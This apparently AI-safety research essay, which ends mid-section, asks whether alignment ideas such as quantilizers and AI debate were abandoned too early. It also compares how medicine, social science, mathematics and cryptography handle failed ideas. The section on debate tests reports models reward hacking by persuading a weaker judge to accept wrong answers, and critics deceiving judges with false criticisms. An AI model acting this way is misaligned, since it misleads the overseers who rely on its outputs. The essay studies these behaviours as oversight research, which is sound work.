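| Microscope AI | Study what a model has learned instead of letting it act. | Still promising. Developers may return to it when the next model looks too dangerous to train. |

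The user admitted that market making had only ever been one post, so there may have been little to abandon. By contrast, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) described every approach it surveyed as a version of CIRL. If CIRL is that broad, people can stop using the name while continuing much of the work.

The objection to CIRL is that an AI will misjudge what people want if it assumes they always act on their real preferences. It will conclude, for example, that someone who keeps breaking a diet doesn't want to lose weight. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching the person for longer cannot fix this. Better assumptions might, so the proof is a reason to change the method but not necessarily to drop it.

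Impact measures had at least one early success. In a simple game, an AI learned to destroy red dots while mostly leaving fragile green patterns alone, even though its training did not specifically penalize damaging them. Many researchers were still pessimistic, and Turner's *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* asked them to explain why. Turner worked on these measures and still had to ask, so the critics had probably not written down their reasons.

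A list like this is not enough to tell whether researchers dropped a good idea. The record is fuller for quantilizers, which have a precise guarantee, and for debate, which researchers kept working on after a serious objection.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced quantilizers, a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The proposal concerns AI systems that look for the action that scores highest on some measure. Someone might ask such a system to make money on the stock market and forget to tell it not to cause a crash. If the most profitable plan involves a crash, the system will choose it.

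A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, which lists possible actions and how likely, for example, a careful human trader would be to choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent of what the trader might have done.

The guarantee follows from the fact that no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If p(a) is the trader's probability of choosing action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

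Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage from a crash. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the trader's. If the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. This limit applies to every harm, so nobody has to foresee the crash or measure the damage.

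But the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the trader would cause a crash once in 1,000 attempts, the limit on the risk of a crash is one in ten. The guarantee also weakens as people ask for more impressive results. A plan that the trader would think of once in a billion attempts might require a q of about one in a billion. The limit would then be a billion times the original risk, which is useless.

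MIRI also recognised that quantilizers give weak protection when a system makes repeated choices. If a disaster requires three bad choices in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each one 100 times as likely. The whole sequence can then become 100³, or one million, times as likely, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain.

Carey (2019) showed in *When to use quantilization* that a quantilizer provides the best available guarantee on the true result if the things the measure leaves out can only make matters worse. That describes the stock market example fairly well, since the forgotten crash is purely harmful. This doesn't mean that anyone can build a quantilizer, and a LessWrong reference page, *Quantilization*, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

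At least one researcher lost confidence in quantilizers while trying to extend them. *Recursive Quantilizers II* corrects problems in an earlier model, then lists reasons to suspect that quantilizers are not the right starting point. Another critic objected that an AI with even a limited goal can come into conflict with people who might shut it down before it finishes. Researchers therefore had several stated reasons to lose interest, even though the basic theorem remained correct. A few people still use the method, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports experiments that combine it with debate.

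### Did language models revive the idea?

A participant in the thread argued that AI companies had ended up using quantilizers by accident. When companies train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. The participant called this penalty basically a more elegant version of quantilization. Both methods are meant to improve on a trusted starting point without moving too far from it.

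RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the usual formula. The model tries to maximise

reward − β × D

where D is the drift, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers, where π(y) is the probability that the new model gives answer y and p(y) is the probability that the original gave it.

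The best possible model under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. An answer that was rare in the original model stays rare unless its reward is high. But the exponential can grow very quickly, and unlike a quantilizer's 1/q, it depends on the reward.

Suppose one answer in a million is disastrous, and a flawed reward gives that answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0.

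| Method | Chance of the disastrous answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Drift penalty, β = 0.05 | 99.8% |

With β = 0.05, the disastrous answer's weight is multiplied by exp(20), or about 485 million, which far more than offsets its original rarity. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it makes no difference whether the flawed reward is 1 or 1,000.

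The drift penalty lacks this guarantee because it limits only average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every answer it keeps 100 times as likely, so its drift is ln 100, or about 4.6. Another model could have the same drift yet give the one-in-a-million disastrous answer about 38 per cent of the time, as long as it stayed close to the original for everything else.

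Developers can recover the guarantee by capping the reward and keeping the penalty strong. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely under the best possible model. Keeping this below 100 requires a β of at least about 0.22. However, developers often use the penalty for a different reason. According to the participant, they added it because the model's writing became incoherent without it, and they may drop it if they find another way to prevent that.

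The participant also pointed out that developers can train a model in several stages and measure drift only from the previous stage. Each stage could then make a bad answer more likely, even if none moved the model far. Two quantilizers in a row have the same weakness. If each can make a bad answer 100 times more likely, together they can make it 10,000 times more likely.

Someone in the discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* doubted that people would ever give good feedback on complex questions, and considered staying close to existing data an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. The motive for quantilizers is very similar. The wide use of the KL penalty shows that staying close to an original model is practical, but it doesn't show that the quantilizer's stronger guarantee is practical too, so it is weak evidence that researchers were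 wrong to lose interest in quantilizers.

### The objection to debate

Debate, in contrast, is still known by that name, and several of its supporters still back it. In this method, two AI debaters can keep breaking a question into smaller ones until they reach something the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that has written a large change to a computer program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first goes through the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that relies on an outside library. Their disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed. A person can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

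In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem, now called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither side can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its divisors, which can take far longer. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but does not know which to challenge.

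If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range into ten again, and the honest debater has to guess again. With one mistake among ten claims in each of six rounds, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. The judge sees a reasonable argument and an opponent who cannot say what is wrong with it. The problem also appeared in early experiments, though nobody had tried to produce it.

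Researchers could reasonably have dropped debate at this point. Irving and Christiano's original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. An honest debater with unlimited power can always find the mistake, but real systems can't always do so.

An early response was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater with limited computing power could then win, with only a constant number of human judgements. But the AI that changed the computer program would have to explain in advance how every part of it worked. Debate would no longer let people skip most of the argument, which had been one of its main attractions.

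### The prover and the estimator

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a second response on its site in June 2025. The new design gives the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, rather than find a mistake. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large.

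In the prime number example, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice does not know either, so she will usually pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Her trick therefore helps her very little, whereas in the older design it would probably have won her the debate.

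Under two main assumptions about honest arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can always win, and that against a dishonest Alice, some Bob wins on average without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

The first condition is that Alice can answer every smaller question she raises. The second is stability, which means that slight doubts about the smaller claims should not add up to a large doubt about the main one. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the main conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

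Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. A 1 per cent chance of error in each step could make the proof almost certain to fail if the errors never occur together.

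Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by expressing a little doubt about every part. The design therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting incorrect ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check mathematical proofs separately, leaving this kind of debate for questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Alice also can't split a claim into many parts, because the computing power the proof allows Bob grows roughly eightfold with each extra part. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular answer wrong. One early reader admired the mathematics but found the paper's title misleading, because the result did not show that obfuscated arguments were no longer a problem.

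An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one claim is given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim separately. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the revised version, dated July 2026. The error did not end the proposal, but anyone who used the earlier theorem was relying on a faulty proof for up to 13 months.

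Other theoretical work on debate continued. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a calculation with s steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited power to find mistakes, so it does not solve the problem from 2020. Another group, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), tries to remove the second debater by extending methods in which a single AI proves its answer to a much weaker checker.

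### Tests of debate

The prover-estimator design has done badly in its first test with trained language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play Alice and Bob in debates about long reading passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, while Alice lost on average and barely changed her behaviour. Her smaller claims often had little to do with the larger one, and Bob tended to give every claim about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

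Most of the experiments used a model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion, but training the largest for 120 rounds took four days and did not solve the problem. They describe the failure as structural but also blame small models, short debates and unreliable feedback, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. They did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, because the models had not learned to debate well enough. They write that the result should not count as a refutation, which is fair because the failure was inconclusive.

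Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each answer was right. Without debate, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the judge read the criticism before deciding.

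Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent when a computer checked the answers against the correct ones. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two. The improvement in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy stayed high for much longer. That could be more useful in practice, because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

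Debate worked for Kenton and colleagues only after they limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The team contrasts its result with a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with false criticisms.

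*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters. Debate helped the judge in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, raising accuracy by 2.5 to about 11 percentage points over a format in which only one AI speaks. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's arguments. But many judges largely trusted the critic. In one pair of models, the judge's success rate was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong.

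Exchanges after the opening criticism added almost nothing. The critic in these tests could also agree with the first AI, and one reader objected that this was more like an assisted grader than a debate. The researchers accepted that their version was not adversarial. This makes it harder to decide whether debate has been revived, because a method called debate can produce good results without the contest between opponents that was supposed to make it safe.

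Elasky and colleagues also published a list of what had not worked. They gave up on having two AI debaters each propose an answer, because they had no reason to engage with each other if the judge looked only at their final answers. They dropped several sets of test questions whose answer keys were often wrong, and others that were too easy for the models.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that debate helps people. Non-experts chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, and about half started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from only one AI did not improve it.

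Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time, so people still made many mistakes after the debate. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that fall could be due to chance.

By late 2026, debate had useful results on questions with known answers and a mathematical response to its main problem. Nobody had shown that the response works in training. Reviewers deciding only on the evidence of 2020 might well have stopped work on debate. Researchers would then have missed the recent gains, but whether this would have been a false rejection depends on tests that no one has run. The people who continued included Irving, who had helped propose debate in 2018 and co-authored the papers from 2023, 2025 and February 2026.

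### Filtering 200 proposals

A careful group of reviewers can still lose good ideas. Suppose researchers make 200 alignment proposals, four of which would eventually prove useful, and a round of review rejects 95 per cent of the bad ones and one of the four useful ones. These numbers are invented, as nobody knows the real ones.

| Stage | Good proposals left | Bad proposals left | Share that are good |
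|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| After one round | 3 | 9.8 | 23% |
| After two independent rounds | 2.25 | 0.49 | 82% |
| After two rounds with the same blind spots | 3 | 9.8 | 23% |

These are averages, so 0.49 bad proposals means about one every two times. One round rejects most of the bad proposals, but those that survive still outnumber the good ones by about three to one. A second independent round removes nearly all the remaining bad proposals, but it also raises the share of good proposals lost from one in four to almost half.

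The second round helps much less if its reviewers share the first group's assumptions. In the last row, the second group repeats every decision of the first, so the second round changes nothing. Real reviewers are probably somewhere between this and full independence. If they repeat the earlier verdict on half the surviving proposals and judge the other half independently, an average of 2.6 good and 5.1 bad proposals remain, so only about a third of the survivors are good.

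Reviewers can lose their independence by asking each other for advice. A grantmaker quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* had doubts about Turner's research but recommended a grant because trusted colleagues were excited about it. Without their support, the grantmaker would probably have recommended less money or none. Taking expert advice was sensible, but an outsider who treated the grant and the colleagues' enthusiasm as separate evidence for the research would have counted the colleagues' opinion twice.

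Discussion can also make people give up correct opinions. In some of Carro and colleagues' experiments, several judges discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer changed it more often than a minority that started with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. Panels of different kinds of judges showed the opposite pattern. These results are a good reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds and to collect their opinions before they talk.

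The number of good proposals dropped also depends on the rule for combining opinions. In the example of two independent rounds, a proposal survives only if both groups approve it. If one approval were enough, an average of 3.75 of the four good proposals would survive, but so would about 19 bad ones. Requiring only one approval may be sensible for follow-up experiments that need few resources. Requiring both makes much more sense when deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, because a false acceptance could be disastrous.

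### Can researchers share results too quickly?

A field has no fixed number of review rounds, and people change their minds as results come in. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to study how this can go wrong. Scientists in the model choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better, observe how often it works, and update their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

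If the better method gives poor results by chance and every scientist hears about them, they may all switch to the worse method. Nobody then tests the better method, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. When scientists hear from only a few colleagues, the poor results spread more slowly and some scientists keep testing the better method. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

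A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. An established method works half the time and a new one works 55 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Five teams each try the new method ten times and drop it if it works fewer than five times.

If the teams pool their 50 results and decide together, they have a 20 per cent chance of dropping the new method. If they decide separately, each has a 26 per cent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do so is about one in 800. At least one team will nearly always continue and may later produce enough evidence to persuade the others.

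Keeping teams separate protects good ideas, but it also makes it more likely that at least one team will continue with a bad one. If the new method is worse and works only 45 per cent of the time, teams that combine their results will wrongly continue with it 28 per cent of the time. With five separate teams, the chance that at least one continues is 97 per cent.

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers, which some researchers in the first half of the twentieth century blamed on bacteria and others on acid. In 1954, Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most people stopped considering the bacterial explanation. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s. They showed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes many ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

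Zollman suggested that the bacterial explanation might have survived if Palmer's result had spread less widely, or if some researchers had been more stubborn. In the model, stubbornness can have the same effect as limited communication, because people with strong opinions keep testing a method after a few bad results. But scientists who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. The community needs disagreement that lasts long enough for it to gather good evidence but eventually ends.

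The ulcer case is memorable because the rejected explanation turned out to be right. Rejected explanations that were wrong rarely become famous, so such stories do not show how often quick agreement is a mistake.

Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues replied in 2017 that Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers put into the model. When they tried a wider range, limited communication helped only with hard problems, those with few scientists, small experiments and two methods of almost equal quality. For easier problems, scientists who shared everything were about as likely to find the better method and found it sooner. In the five-team example, the chance that the teams jointly drop the better method falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent if each team runs 100 trials instead of ten.

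They concluded that advising scientists to communicate less is generally a bad idea, because people rarely know whether their problem is hard enough for less communication to help. Some alignment research resembles the hard case, because the field has only several hundred full-time researchers, many experiments are small, and results can vary a lot between runs of the same method. Comparisons such as Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders against a simple probe, which other researchers repeated on 113 datasets, are closer to the easy case.

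The model applies less well to conceptual proposals. Its scientists see how often a method succeeds, but there is no such record for a plan to control a superintelligent system. An objection to such a plan may also be a proof that everyone should accept immediately, rather than a run of bad luck. Hiding the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano described from some researchers would have protected debate only by keeping them ignorant of a real flaw. Publishing it let others look for a solution.

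Funders could get much of the benefit Zollman described without restricting communication, by paying one or two teams to continue with an idea after most others have left. In the five-team example, everyone could share all their results as long as one team agreed beforehand to finish 100 trials. If the new method works 55 per cent of the time, that team has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing it succeed in at least half the trials. If it works only 45 per cent of the time, the chance of that result, which would then be misleading, is about 18 per cent. The test would occupy one team instead of five.

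## How do other fields treat failed ideas?

A funder who wants to keep a neglected idea alive needs to know what happened when other people tried it. Alignment has no complete list of projects that would show this. Some other fields have such lists, and researchers have used them to count the projects whose results were never published.

### Where null results disappear

One of these lists belongs to TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. Since 2010 it has accepted about 23 per cent of the proposals social scientists have submitted. Other researchers review each design, and TESS requires a sample large enough to detect a real effect. An experiment that finds nothing is therefore unlikely to have failed just because it was too small or badly planned.

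Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what became of the experiments TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for resulting papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. They learned both the results and the fate of 221 experiments. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses failed, and mixed otherwise.

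| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Authors published 62 per cent of the strong results and 21 per cent of the null ones. But once they had written a paper, the result made little difference to whether it was published. Journals published 10 of the 17 papers with null results (59 per cent) and 56 of the 87 with strong results (64 per cent).

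Most of the missing null results were therefore lost before any editor saw a paper. If authors had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still published 59 per cent of the null papers, about 27 would have appeared instead of 10. If journals had published null papers at the same rate as strong ones, but authors had written no more of them, only 11 would have appeared.

This calculation probably understates the journals' role in keeping null results unpublished. Authors presumably wrote up the null results they thought most likely to be accepted, so journals might have rejected a larger share of the others. Expecting rejection also deterred researchers from writing up their results. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen believed that a null result could not be published, even if they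 found it interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

### Failures that reappear as successes

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, and must state in advance how they will measure and analyse the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with medical journal articles about the same drugs.

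The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published in a journal. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and three were published as unsuccessful. The other 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought made them look successful. A doctor who relied on journals would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent, while the FDA had judged only 38 out of 74 positive, or 51 per cent.

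In each of those 11 trials, the drug had no significant effect on the outcome the company had chosen beforehand. Two of the articles mentioned this but gave more prominence to a better result, and nine left it out. An alignment team could do the same by testing a method on ten benchmarks and building the paper around the one where it did best. Counting unpublished projects would not reveal this.

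Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo as a fraction of the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, so the drugs did help, but the bias would have led a reader of the journals to overestimate the benefit: it was about a quarter smaller than the published figure. The comparison could not show whether authors had failed to submit the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them.

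Researchers often say they would publish more failures if they could. In a 2022 survey of researchers in France who worked in chemistry, physics, engineering and environmental science, 81 per cent had produced relevant negative results and 75 per cent were willing to publish them, but only 12.5 per cent had had the opportunity (Library Learning Space, 2024). Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, though. The TESS researchers were free to submit their null results, and most never wrote them up. Machine learning has workshops for negative results, but authors still have to find time to write the papers.

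### Did registering heart trials change the results?

Since 2000, researchers have been able to register clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American website. A team that registers has to name its main outcome before it publishes, which makes it harder to switch later to one with better results. Suppose a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of appearing to help on any one measure. A team that tries ten unrelated measures and reports the best has a 22 per cent chance of announcing a success.

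Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the teams that published before 2000 had registered their trials beforehand, but all of the later teams had. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57 per cent) but only two of the 25 later ones (8 per cent).

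Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If those teams had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the two real successes are among the 12. That success rate, 48 to 56 per cent, is about the same as before 2000.

The comparison suggests that registration caused the change but cannot show it, because every later team registered and no earlier team did. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin point out that routine care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve outcomes. The Institute had also become more involved in designing its trials.

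Their list of trials raises two further doubts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and so before the website opened. The later trials also had harder targets. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Only four of the 25 later trials had a main outcome of that kind, while the rest counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing enough deaths for a trial to detect.

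A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them, and only 33 found that the treatment significantly improved the main outcome.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Some psychology journals go further than registration and offer registered reports. Before anyone collects data, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing the paper, so it can't later reject the paper because of a null result.

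Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers, which they found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 per cent of the registered reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. The figure for ordinary papers is too high to be believable, because even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would have supported only about 80 per cent of them. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support, which may explain some of the excess.

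But researchers chose their own format. They may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, or when they suspect that an attempt to repeat someone else's study will fail. They would then get more null results whichever format they used.

Van den Akker and colleagues tested preregistration on its own, excluding registered reports. They took 193 psychology studies whose authors had recorded their plans in advance and paired each with an unregistered study that cited similar work and came out in the same year. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69 per cent for the preregistered studies and 68 per cent for the others. Preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people instead of 116, but adjusting for this didn't change the comparison.

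One explanation is that a preregistered study can still go unpublished, because its authors may lose interest in a null result or an editor who knows the result can reject it. With a registered report, the journal has already agreed to publish, so the authors have a much better reason to finish the study. If that is right, the journal's promise to publish matters more than recording the plan in advance.

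The two comparisons are not similar enough to prove this. Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, while van den Akker and colleagues tried to include all of them, which probably lowered their figure for ordinary papers. Researchers who preregister may also be more careful, or earlier in their careers, than those who don't.

### How many trials still go unreported?

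Registration works only if people report what happened. US law requires research teams to post results from many trials of drugs and medical devices on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* says teams must report within 12 months of collecting their last data on the main outcome. It also describes fines for teams that ignore the rules. But most of the half a million studies on the site fall outside these rules, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Early safety trials and studies of behavioural treatments, for instance, are exempt.

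*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached this point between 2014 and 2017. Five years later, 19 per cent had released no results, not even a conference abstract. Only 46 per cent had posted a summary on the website, compared with 77 per cent in earlier research on trials that the reporting rules cover. The gap suggests that a legal duty helps, but drug companies run many of the trials under those rules and may have more staff for the paperwork. More recent trials may have a different record.

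Even so, the 19 per cent figure is useful. Medicine can estimate how many results are missing because the registry includes trials with no public results.

### Proving that a method cannot work

Mathematicians seldom register their plans, and most of their failed attempts go unpublished too. But they have one highly respected way to publish a failure, which is to prove a barrier, a theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot solve a problem.

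The best-known barriers concern P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution to a problem can always find one quickly too. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For example, a computer can quickly check a school timetable for clashes, but nobody knows a method that always finds a timetable without clashes quickly. P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe the two are different, but the question is still open.

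Early on, researchers hoped to prove that P and NP differ by adapting Alan Turing's proof that no program can predict whether every other program will eventually stop. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that this type of argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. They imagined giving every program an oracle, a device that instantly answers one kind of question. Turing's argument relies on running programs but not on how they work, so it remains valid if the programs can consult an oracle. Any answer this type of argument gave about P and NP would therefore have to hold with every oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that neither answer does, by finding one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

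An oracle with a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s can make them different. The problem is to decide whether the list contains a string of length n. Anyone who has such a string can confirm it with a single question, so the problem is in NP. But a program without one must search, and if n is 50, there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible strings (2⁵⁰), while a program limited to n³ steps can ask about at most 125,000.

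The mathematicians can therefore write the list to defeat the program. They leave off every string the program checks. If the program outputs that the list has no string of that length, they add one that it never checked. If it outputs that there is one, they add none. The program is wrong either way, and they can do the same for every other program, using a different length each time.

This theorem is a negative result about a method, but it also showed that a successful proof would have to use some fact about how computers work that can fail when an oracle is added. Around 1990, researchers found arguments of this kind by turning logical formulas into polynomials. They used these arguments to prove a theorem about how much a weak checker can learn by questioning a powerful prover it does not trust, and that theorem later influenced the theory of AI debate. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi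 Wigderson proved that a broad class of these newer arguments cannot settle P versus NP either.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had meanwhile found a different kind of barrier. A common strategy was to look for a property that a hard function has but no function computed by a small circuit has. In the known proofs, random functions usually had the property too, and it was fairly easy to test for. Razborov and Rudich realised that such a test would distinguish random functions from those that small circuits compute. Modern cryptography depends on small circuits whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random, so if it is secure, the strategy must fail for properties of this kind.

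Alignment has a few results like these, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring what people want and Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training honest AI. Like the 1975 theorem, both point to what a successful method would have to add.

A barrier can still mislead people who forget its conditions. Someone who took Baker, Gill and Solovay's 1975 theorem to mean that P versus NP was hopeless might have missed the new methods that appeared in 1990. Doctors made a similar mistake with ulcers when they took one large null result to rule out a bacterial cause. A barrier also requires a precise definition of the methods it covers. Baker, Gill and Solovay could define theirs as every argument that still works with an oracle, but nobody has a comparable definition of "plans that use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones".

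### Inviting people to break a design

Cryptographers look for flaws more directly, by publishing a design in full and waiting for other people to attack it. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new digital signature schemes, which let a computer verify who sent a message. It wanted schemes that would stay secure against a powerful quantum computer. NIST received 50 submissions, accepted 40 for a first round and kept 14 for a second (NIST, 2025). In December 2025, Liu encouraged cryptographers to keep attacking the schemes and looking for errors in their security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). Nine schemes were left by May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

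One of the nine was HAWK, which four cryptographers had introduced in December 2022. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A secret transformation disguises a simple lattice, and the public key describes the disguised version. An attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. HAWK was fast, its signatures took up just 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic.

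Ludo Pulles, a member of the HAWK team, and Daniël van Gent proved that HAWK would be much easier to break if an attacker could find an extra symmetry, meaning a non-obvious way of moving the disguised lattice exactly onto itself. The attacker could then search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, so the result did not yet threaten HAWK. Pulles still presented it at NIST's conference in September 2025 (Pulles 2025, *Hawk*).

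### A false alarm in June

The first dramatic claim against HAWK in 2026 was wrong. On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues posted *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026), which described an attack that would break even large versions in a reasonable time. The attack keeps re-disguising the key at random until it produces a version that is unusually easy to solve. Its running time depends on how many tries this takes, and the estimate relied on four unproved assumptions. Nelson and colleagues called the assumptions very plausible but said they had not tested them and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

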